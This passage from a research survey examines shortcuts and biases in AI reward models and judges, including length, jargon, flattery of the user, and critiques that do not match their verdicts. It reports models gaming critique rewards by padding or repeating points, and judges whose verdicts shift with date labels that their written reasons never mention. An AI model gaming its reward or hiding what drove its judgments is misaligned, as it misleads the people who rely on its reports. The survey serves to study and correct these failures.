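Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. The best-fitting length-only model has an average loss of 0.33 on the original pairs. A network that always recognized the more accurate answer could get its loss close to zero, but accuracy is hard to recognize. If the network could recognize it only 80% of the time, relying on accuracy alone would give a loss of 0.50, higher than the length-only model's. A network that combined the two would still tend to follow length when they conflicted, because length is the better predictor in these data.

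Low accuracy can also mislead. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the answer raters had rejected in 26% of pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged which answers were more helpful and harmless, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Some of the reward model's errors may therefore be questionable ratings, although the two models could also share a bias.

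### Editing one feature at a time

A more direct test uses matched pairs:

1. Choose a feature, such as length, and decide what has to stay the same, such as correctness.
2. Edit a set of answers to add or remove the feature.
3. Check that nothing else changed.
4. Compare the reward model's scores for the two versions.
5. Have people judge the same pairs.

The last step distinguishes a model that copies raters' bias from one that exaggerates it. A reward model that prefers padded answers 60% of the time has copied people's bias if they also prefer them 60% of the time, but not if they prefer them only 30% of the time.

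Matching percentages can hide disagreement, because a model and a group of people could each prefer the padded version in half the pairs, but in different halves. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore report both skew, the share of pairs in which the model scores the edited version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from that of most people.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to regress scores on features, as researchers do with votes. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label answers for 19 features. With the other labeled features held equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher afterward. The change suggests what the model learned from the dataset, but unlabeled features could account for part of the difference.

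### Side effects of an edit

Language models usually do the editing, and they often change more than they were told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

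Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that begins with "It", and this version also scored −5.6. Since neither rewrite contains typos, comparing them gives the right result, which is no effect. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten without the feature, $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts the feature back, and $r$ is the score. As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

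The proof that this method works assumes that side effects are the same, on average, whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. Typo corrections plausibly meet the first condition, but the side effects of changing an answer's length may not. A rewriter may add information when it lengthens an answer and remove the same information when it shortens the answer again, so the side effect wouldn't cancel out.

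The method also provides a check on the edits. If the first rewrite changed only the intended feature, reversing it should restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of HH-RLHF answers and then changed it back, the scores did not return to their original values.

For real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did. So part of the length bias reported in earlier tests may have come from other differences between the long and short answers.

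### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose human results appeared in the previous section, used double rewriting to test four open reward models on length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. To add jargon, they rewrote a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure as a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". To add vagueness, they replaced a few specific claims with many general ones.

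Averaged over the five features, the reward models favored the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in over half the pairs.

The models matched people much more closely on structure. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with them in about 15% of pairs. Most of that agreement could arise by chance. A model that picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree with people in only about 19% of pairs, because people also chose that version in most pairs. People were split about evenly on agreement with the user, so choosing at random would produce about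 50% disagreement. The models disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs, so they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which agreeable answers people would like.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen. The mean across the five features was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a strong reward model's, so on average people slightly favored responses with less of the features that raised the model's scores.

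The team examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data to see where the models might have learned this. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, which is no more often than raters did in the training data but far more often than people did on the edited pairs. Technical terms may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, but the edits added the terms without the expertise, and the models apparently failed to distinguish the two cases.

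General-purpose language models acting as judges had a different weakness, a bias toward agreeable answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The team then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. With 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but the changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o also made the test edits, following similar instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its way of adding jargon.

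### Setting style against correctness

In the length-only example, the decisive test was to make the better answer the shorter one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark on this principle. It contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, or a suitable and an unsuitable reply to a request that raises safety concerns. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per question, which the benchmark groups as follows:

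- In easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and zero on hard ones. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. In 2024, one of the leading reward models, from the Skywork family, scored only 46.6% on hard comparisons, which is slightly worse than guessing. Its overall average was about 70%. (Newer reward models have since replaced those in this test.)

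In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised the score to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that the longer wrong answer has about a 54% chance of beating the correct one.

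The three styles also differ in content, because GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones. A preference for the detailed versions could reflect their extra information. But extra information is a poor reason to prefer a wrong answer, and the hard comparisons measure how often a reward model prefers one.

### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have tried to remove known biases, especially the preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models that were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, along with an older one from 2023 based on a network called DeBERTa. For each of a set of school math problems, they collected an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length, and a much longer version of the correct one. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the correct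 solution to the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Correct solution of similar length | Much longer correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

On this task, the DeBERTa model behaves much like the length-only model. Someone who tested it only with long correct solutions would think it was good at math, but it does no better than chance when the lengths are similar. The four newer models often score a shorter wrong solution above a longer correct one, which Fein and colleagues attribute to efforts to eliminate the preference for verbose answers.

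A simple correlation would not have shown this reversal. On the varied questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the newer models' scores still correlate positively with answer length, at about 0.27 to 0.47. These questions differ from the math problems, but longer answers to them may also be better.

All five models penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also generally preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same wrong answer with it, even though hedging would have been more honest.

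The order of options also mattered. When a question listed several possible answers, the newer models tended to do better if the correct one came first, while the DeBERTa model favored the last. The effect was largest on school math and varied a lot between models.

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers chose questions for which each model scored the correct answer highest without any suggestion from the user. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the models scored the wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time. Ignorance of the subject does not explain these errors well, since the models had already ranked the answers correctly.

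Fein and colleagues found that the reward models make errors of a particular kind. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they did not have people judge the same answers, so their results can't show whether raters would make these errors too.

### Finding a feature inside the network

Fein and colleagues also looked for these features in the networks' internal activity. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. To find how answer length is represented, the researchers averaged the lists for verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction in the space of possible activity. This direction serves as a linear probe, since the amount of activity along it indicates how verbose the answer is.

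The researchers then removed the feature by subtracting that activity:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $h$ is the original list of numbers, $p$ is the direction, and $p \cdot h$ is the amount of activity along it. Suppose the list contains only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activity along it is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the subtraction leaves 0.8 and −0.6. If the final layer simply adds the two numbers, the score falls from 3 to 0.2.

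If the final layer instead multiplies the first number by 0.8 and the second by −0.6 before adding them, the score is 1 both before and after the subtraction. A probe can then read information about length from the network, but the score doesn't depend on that information.

Removing the length direction did change the real models' scores. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on long correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill at math disappeared. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, close to its accuracy on shorter solutions. Removing a direction for hedged wording reduced the average penalty for uncertainty to almost zero.

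After this second change, the models on average still scored direct wording higher when they ranked the correct answer first, but scored hedged wording higher when they did not. This suggests that the models contained some information about how likely an answer was to be correct, which their general tendency to score hedged answers lower had obscured.

A direction may capture more than its name suggests. Verbose solutions also contain more explanation, so subtracting the "length" direction may remove some of that too. It did carry over to other material, however. The direction found with math problems reduced the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on that benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. (Whether such corrections survive when developers optimize answers against the score needs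 a separate test.)

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On math questions, subtracting a direction for agreement made AllenAI-Llama-8B accept wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%. On questions the model had got wrong, subtracting the direction also cut its acceptance of correct suggestions from 96% to 28%.

A further test helps explain the difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish two kinds of answers from the reward model's internal activity, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For verbose and concise solutions in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the information that a classifier of this type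 could use. For answers that agree with a correct user and answers that agree with a mistaken one, the first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77, depending on the reward model.

The internal activity therefore contains no single direction that cleanly separates harmful agreement from helpful agreement. These classifiers can only find linear patterns, so the networks may still encode the difference in a more complicated form. But a developer can't use this method to remove one kind of agreement without affecting the other.

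### Features that nobody chose in advance

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a network that learns its own large set of features. It describes another network's internal activity as a combination of these features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what they have in common.

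*SAFER* (2025) applies this to an existing reward model, using chosen and rejected answers from a safety dataset to find features related to safety. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead build the autoencoder into a new reward model called SARM. Its score is a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. A feature with activity 2 and weight 0.1 adds exactly 0.2 to the score, so someone can see how much each feature contributed.

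The meaning of a feature is much less certain. GPT-4o wrote SARM's descriptions after reading texts that activated each feature. It described one positively weighted feature as concerning ethical considerations, but one of the texts that activated the feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly detect a polite closing line. A label like this is a hypothesis, and a matched pair of texts, one with the closing line and one without, could test it.

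Zhang, Shi and colleagues also multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. The scores of suitable answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of other answers hardly changed. Changing a feature's weight can affect only the scores of answers in which the feature is active, so this result is evidence that the feature is mostly active in suitable answers to safety questions.

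This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest in the paper's comparison. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

### Recognizing which model wrote an answer

Some shortcuts come from how developers assemble a dataset. If answers from one language model usually win, a reward model can do well by recognizing that model's style. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in two datasets, including PRISM, whose answers come from 21 language models.

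The same small reward model was trained on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with each rated pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. A pair's memorization is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the rater's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If these averages are 90% and 40%, the 50-point difference means the models learned the choice by seeing it. If they are 95% and 93%, the models could predict the choice from the rest of the data.

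In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strongest determinant of a reward model's performance was which language models had written the answers. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have relied on differences in the text. They learned to favor answers from the language models that raters tended to favor, and they memorized the exceptions. When a usually successful language model lost, the reward models often predicted the wrong winner unless they had trained on that pair.

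The reward models predicted that longer answers would win and had to memorize cases in which a shorter one did. They also predicted that answers that complied with the request would win, and memorized cases in which raters preferred a refusal. A sparse autoencoder showed that the most heavily memorized pairs in PRISM typically had a very brief winning answer, sometimes a single word.

In the other dataset, Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a shortcut. They memorized choices by less educated participants, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

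Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these associations do not prove what causes the scores. Their reward models had only 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. They also trained each model three times longer than was best for predicting new choices, which probably increased memorization.

Some evidence suggests that stronger reward models have the same problem. Fein and colleagues estimated how closely an answer matched a language model's style by measuring how much more predictable it was to that model than to others. The correlations with reward scores were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This too is only an association, since answers in that model's style may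 also be better.

Testing on new pairs from the same 21 language models would not expose this shortcut, because raters would keep preferring answers from the same models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on answers from language models that are not in the training data.

### What a failure or a pass shows

When an edit changes the score, the model relies on the edited feature or on something else that changed with it. The feature itself becomes the more likely explanation if double rewriting gives the same result, or if subtracting the feature's direction removes the effect. This still doesn't show that the model is wrong to reward the feature, since the feature may also make answers better. The failure is clearest when the edited answer is still wrong but now scores higher than a correct one.

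If editing a feature leaves the scores unchanged, the model doesn't depend on that feature for those answers, though it may for others. Even 100 pairs with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. An average effect of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions, for instance if a model rewards length in advice and penalizes it in math.

A test for one feature doesn't show whether a reward model relies on others, and *DynaCF* (2026) points out that many methods for dealing with shortcuts depend on a list of features drawn up in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead has a language model suggest features that might explain a particular preference of the reward model, whether or not that preference is right. Each feature is one that a small edit could add or remove. These suggestions can lengthen the list, but nobody can show that it is complete.

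Testing whether a reward model represents a feature that makes answers good requires changing that feature. Suppose that correcting the diagnosis of the overwatered houseplant raises the score whether the answer is long or short, confident or hesitant, and whichever language model wrote it. Then the score depends on the diagnosis in these answers, and length, confidence and authorship don't explain the increase. Repeating the test on other plants, with errors that people actually make, would show whether the model can recognize a correct diagnosis more generally or has only learned that yellow leaves often mean too much water.

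## Checking the reasons a reward model gives

Editing an answer and comparing scores can show what a reward model relies on, but only for features that someone thought to edit. A generative reward model writes out reasons before its verdict, but those reasons may be poor or may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict.

### Counting the human reasons that a model recovers

Rationale consistency compares a model's reasons with the ones that raters wrote down in HelpSteer3. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues compute it in four steps:

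1. GPT-5 splits the raters' comments on a pair of answers into single, specific reasons. It merges duplicates and drops vague remarks and points on which the raters contradict each other.
2. The model under test reads the prompt and both answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and gives its verdict.
3. Another language model scores how fully each of these reasons covers each human one, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully covered).
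4. The reasons are then matched one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total score.

Dividing the total by the number of human reasons gives the result for one pair, and rationale consistency is the average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k},$$

where $S_k$ is the total score for pair $k$ and $h_k$ is the number of human reasons. One-to-one matching prevents a model from getting credit several times for one broad remark, such as "A ignores the instructions". The test set contains 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.4 human reasons each.

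In the paper's advertising example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips. The ads should suggest playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and the limit is 100, which the raters took to mean characters. They preferred answer B, and their comments contained four reasons:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for ads.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

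The last reason is a criticism of B, the winning response. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emojis and separates its options clearly. None of these match the four reasons, so its score is 0. The larger model o3 gave as reasons that A is too long, that A doesn't name the product, and that B doesn't mention playing in advance. These match three of the four, for a score of 0.75. Finding that A is too long requires counting characters, because its first ad has 119 with hashtags and 95 without them. The reason o3-mini gave about length only repeats B's label.

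Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The verdicts of o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Using a stronger model to match the reasons hardly changed the results. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with different raters (a rank correlation of 0.85).

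A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how many of these reasons a second group of raters would give, because two people can agree on the better answer and notice different faults. The measure also does not account for whether a model's remaining reasons are true, so a model that recovers three of four human reasons scores 0.75 even if it gives two other reasons that are false.

### Why a right verdict reveals little about the reasons

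Wang, Wang and colleagues looked at the same problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare a model's critique (its written assessment of two answers) with a human's, and counted the model's critique as flawed if it differed too much. In one example, a generative reward model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Its critique described both answers as factually correct and praised the first for its structure, whereas the human wrote that the second contained historical errors.

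Gemini 2.5 Pro produced flawed critiques for 26% of its correct verdicts, and RM-R1, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters, did so for 44%. In mathematics, however, models very rarely reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible outcomes. A verdict picks one of two answers, so a guess is right half the time, whereas a math problem has so many possible answers that a guess is seldom right.

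A simple calculation shows how much luck could explain. Suppose a model either recognizes the better answer or tosses a coin. It then guesses right as often as it guesses wrong. If 82% of its verdicts are correct, the other 18% are unlucky guesses, and there should be about as many lucky ones. Lucky guesses would then make up 18/82, or 22%, of its correct verdicts. The last column of this table applies the calculation to three models:

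| Model | Correct verdicts | Share of these with a flawed critique | Share expected from lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 24% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65% | 44% | 54% |

Luck could therefore account for most of Gemini's flawed critiques, but leaves more of Claude's unexplained. RM-R1 has fewer flawed critiques than the calculation predicts, perhaps because some of its wrong verdicts come from a consistent mistake rather than guessing. Shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer, can also produce correct verdicts with poor reasons.

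The contrast with mathematics may also come partly from how the researchers measured it. They compared math solutions with reference solutions, but critiques with what particular raters wrote, so a critique that found a real fault the raters missed would count as flawed.

### How training on verdicts changes the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a generative reward model in the usual way, by rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons that were only about style and reasons that nobody could verify also became more common.

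The researchers' explanation is that checking an answer takes work, while relying on easier cues earns almost the same reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vocabulary of critiques. The model they trained only on verdicts more often used words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the one they also trained on human critiques more often used "incorrect" and "unrelated".

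Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". They cite a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which uses the term for a model that behaves well during training to protect a different goal of its own. The results from Wang, Liu and colleagues don't show an intent to deceive, and there is no sign that o3-mini detected that the ads were too long and hid it. Training on verdicts alone doesn't reward a model for writing good reasons, which is enough to explain why the reasons get worse.

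### Rewarding the reasons as well

To prevent this decline, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons. A wrong verdict earns nothing, and neither does a right verdict with no matching reasons. The score for the reasons is their average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k \in M}\frac{m_k}{k},$$

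where $h$ is the number of human reasons, $M$ is the set of positions at which the model's reasons match, and $m_k$ is the number of matches among its first $k$ reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the model's first, second and fifth reasons match. The score is $(1 + 1 + 3/5)/4$, or 0.65. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is $(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4$, or 0.36.

This training raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37. On creative writing it rose by only about 0.01, although that still avoided the drop to 0.17 that verdict-only training caused. Verdicts also became more accurate on RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness, and on JudgeBench, which contains harder questions in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding:

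| Benchmark and model size | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14 billion parameters | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, 30 billion parameters | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 14 billion parameters | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30 billion parameters | 75.7% | 82.0% |

These gains are stronger evidence for the method than the rise in consistency, because JudgeBench tests whether a model picks the objectively correct answer, not whether it agrees with raters. Learning to give the raters' reasons apparently helped the models find real errors.

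One-sided praise also fell to 0.05% of reasons, but the model could have changed how it writes without comparing more carefully. GPT-5 had instructions to keep only the raters' points about problems, so praise had little chance of matching a human reason and earning a reward.

Rewarding only the reasons failed because the models began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with them. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons a person would give without basing its verdict on them.

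Wang, Wang and colleagues use a milder reward. It is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the verdict is right and the critique is close enough to the human one. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs have human critiques, so for the others a second reward model estimates whether a critique deserves the bonus. They keep updating this second model during training because the critiques change and its estimates would otherwise become less accurate.

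A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when trained on verdicts alone. The paper gives the method's average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual results. When the researchers used the two reward models to train language models, AI judges preferred the answers from the new method 52% of the time and those from the verdict-only method 39%. The rest were ties.

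The model could game the reward for critiques. At first the reward measured only how many of the human points a critique covered, and the model learned to write too many points. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalized points that matched none of the human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating the same point, so they instructed the language model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

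### Matching raters' reasons is still prediction

Both methods use the raters' stated reasons as the standard. Wang, Liu and colleagues even train their model with a prompt to predict which answer human experts will favor. A model can therefore do well by learning what raters tend to write, just as a scalar reward model can do well by learning what they tend to choose.

In the houseplant example, suppose the raters who chose answer B, which gives the wrong diagnosis, complained that A names no product and doesn't explain how long to let the soil dry. Both complaints are specific and true. A model that repeats them and chooses B would score 1 for rationale consistency, while a model that points out B's wrong diagnosis would score 0. The raters may also be mistaken about why they chose B, since people often can't reliably report the reasons for their choices.

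An alternative is to check a model's reasons against the answers themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an AI evaluator accepts a reason if it identifies a specific and substantive fault in the rejected answer, or a strength that only the chosen answer has. The evaluator rejects generic statements and remarks about formatting. With this method, a model could get credit for finding a fault that every rater missed, if the evaluator can tell real faults from imaginary ones.

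Language models used as evaluators often misjudge whether a critique is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The differences are large, though the sample is small.

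*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a similar weakness in explanations of why a system denied a request. Three AI judges rated the correctness of the reasons at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 84% to 89% of explanations. But given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, a judge would have rated the faithful one higher only 54% to 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. An explanation can evidently seem correct to a reader without reflecting the actual decision.

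### Changing the feature that the model cites

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that sees only the text of an explanation can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterward. Rationale consistency can't either, because it compares only lists of reasons. *RFEval* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models more generally, accuracy neither requires nor guarantees faithful reasoning.

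A better test is to change the feature that the model cites. Suppose a generative reward model prefers B because B recommends a specific remedy:

1. Remove the remedy from B, change as little else as possible, and run the model again. Its confidence in B should fall.
2. Restore B and add an equally specific remedy to A. The model's confidence in A should rise.
3. Make an edit of similar size to something the model didn't cite. This should have less effect.

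It is better to measure confidence than to look only at the verdict. If B also wins on length, removing the remedy may lower the model's confidence in B from 80% to 65% without changing its choice. The remedy would still have contributed. (As with other matched pairs, a failed test can also be the fault of a clumsy edit.)

*RewardExplainer* uses the first two edits to test features that a language model suggests to explain a scalar reward model's preferences. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Yet someone who read its explanations could correctly predict, 75% to 79% of the time, which answer the reward model preferred. An explanation can therefore let a reader predict the reward model's preference without naming a feature that the score depends on.

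The researchers then trained smaller models to produce explanations that pass the tests. This training raised the share of suggested features that passed both tests, but only to between 38% and 48%.

These figures concern explanations written by an outside model. A generative reward model might explain its own verdicts better, because the process that produces the verdict also produces the reasons. But the model could still pass every test on the features it cites while leaving out another feature that affects its verdict.

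### Influences that the reasons leave out

To look for influences that the stated reasons omit, researchers can change a detail that shouldn't matter, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six language models acting as judges. They labeled each answer, for example as dating from 1950 or from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

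The table shows how many percentage points more often five of the judges chose an answer when its label gave the newer date, and how often their reasons mentioned the date:

| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: date mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
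| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. All six models are now old, so newer judges may behave differently. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study, also found that labels of the same kind changed verdicts but were never mentioned in the written justifications.

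A judge can sometimes reasonably prefer a newer answer, since an explanation from 1950, for example, may be out of date. But the judge should then give the date as a reason, as Gemma and Qwen often did on factual questions. The date seems less relevant to a short story, and even these two judges rarely mentioned it there.

Someone who read only GPT-4o's reasons would have found no mention of an influence that shifted its choices by 30 points. The judges' failure to mention the influence doesn't show that they were concealing it, any more than the stocking shoppers' failure to mention position showed concealment.

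Features of the text can have the same effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges reward length and then describe it as "detail", much as the raters in the houseplant example called a long answer thorough. They had five small open models compare two summaries with the same content. When they padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favor rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding.

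### Whether the written reasons do any work

Still, removing written reasons usually makes judges worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves first with judges told to give only a verdict. It measured consistency by checking whether the answer a judge scored higher when rating each answer separately was also the one it preferred in a direct comparison. Most judges were less consistent without written reasons. On hard cases, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

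So writing reasons affects the verdict, at least in weaker judges, but this doesn't show that the content of the reasons matters. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that altering a model's written reasoning changed its decisions mainly because it disrupted the format. It also found that rewarding the model for depending on its reasoning did not measurably improve its faithfulness. A test on a reward model should therefore also replace the reasons with irrelevant text in the same format. If this changes the verdict as much as reversing the reasons does, the verdict probably depends on having some text there, whatever its content.

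The order in which a judge writes its reasons and verdict also matters. Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. In the ordinary one, the judge gives a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on these criteria, with supporting quotations, before giving a verdict. It can't change the notes afterward and must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

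| Effect of padding one summary | Ordinary | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that fit the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The judges were more susceptible to padding when they considered criteria first, perhaps because they then had more criteria under which to reward it. Fixing the evidence in advance nearly eliminated the shift. This may be partly because the procedure also produced more ties, which are correct when two summaries have the same content but would be less useful when one answer is better. The experiment covered only summaries and had no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

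Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could quote both answers accurately, ignore every misleading label, and still base its decision on a feature missing from its notes.

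## Training a reward model on the grounds of approval

Developers can also try to train a reward model to learn the grounds of approval. One method rewards a generative model for stating the raters' reasons. Others change the training data, loss or network of a scalar model. All these methods add information or assumptions to the raters' choices, and how much they have to add depends on what the choices alone reveal.

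### What choices can reveal by themselves

A single choice reveals little. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, it doesn't determine how much the rater valued caution or concision. Many choices together can reveal the causes of approval, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions that are sufficient for this. Three of them are especially hard to meet:

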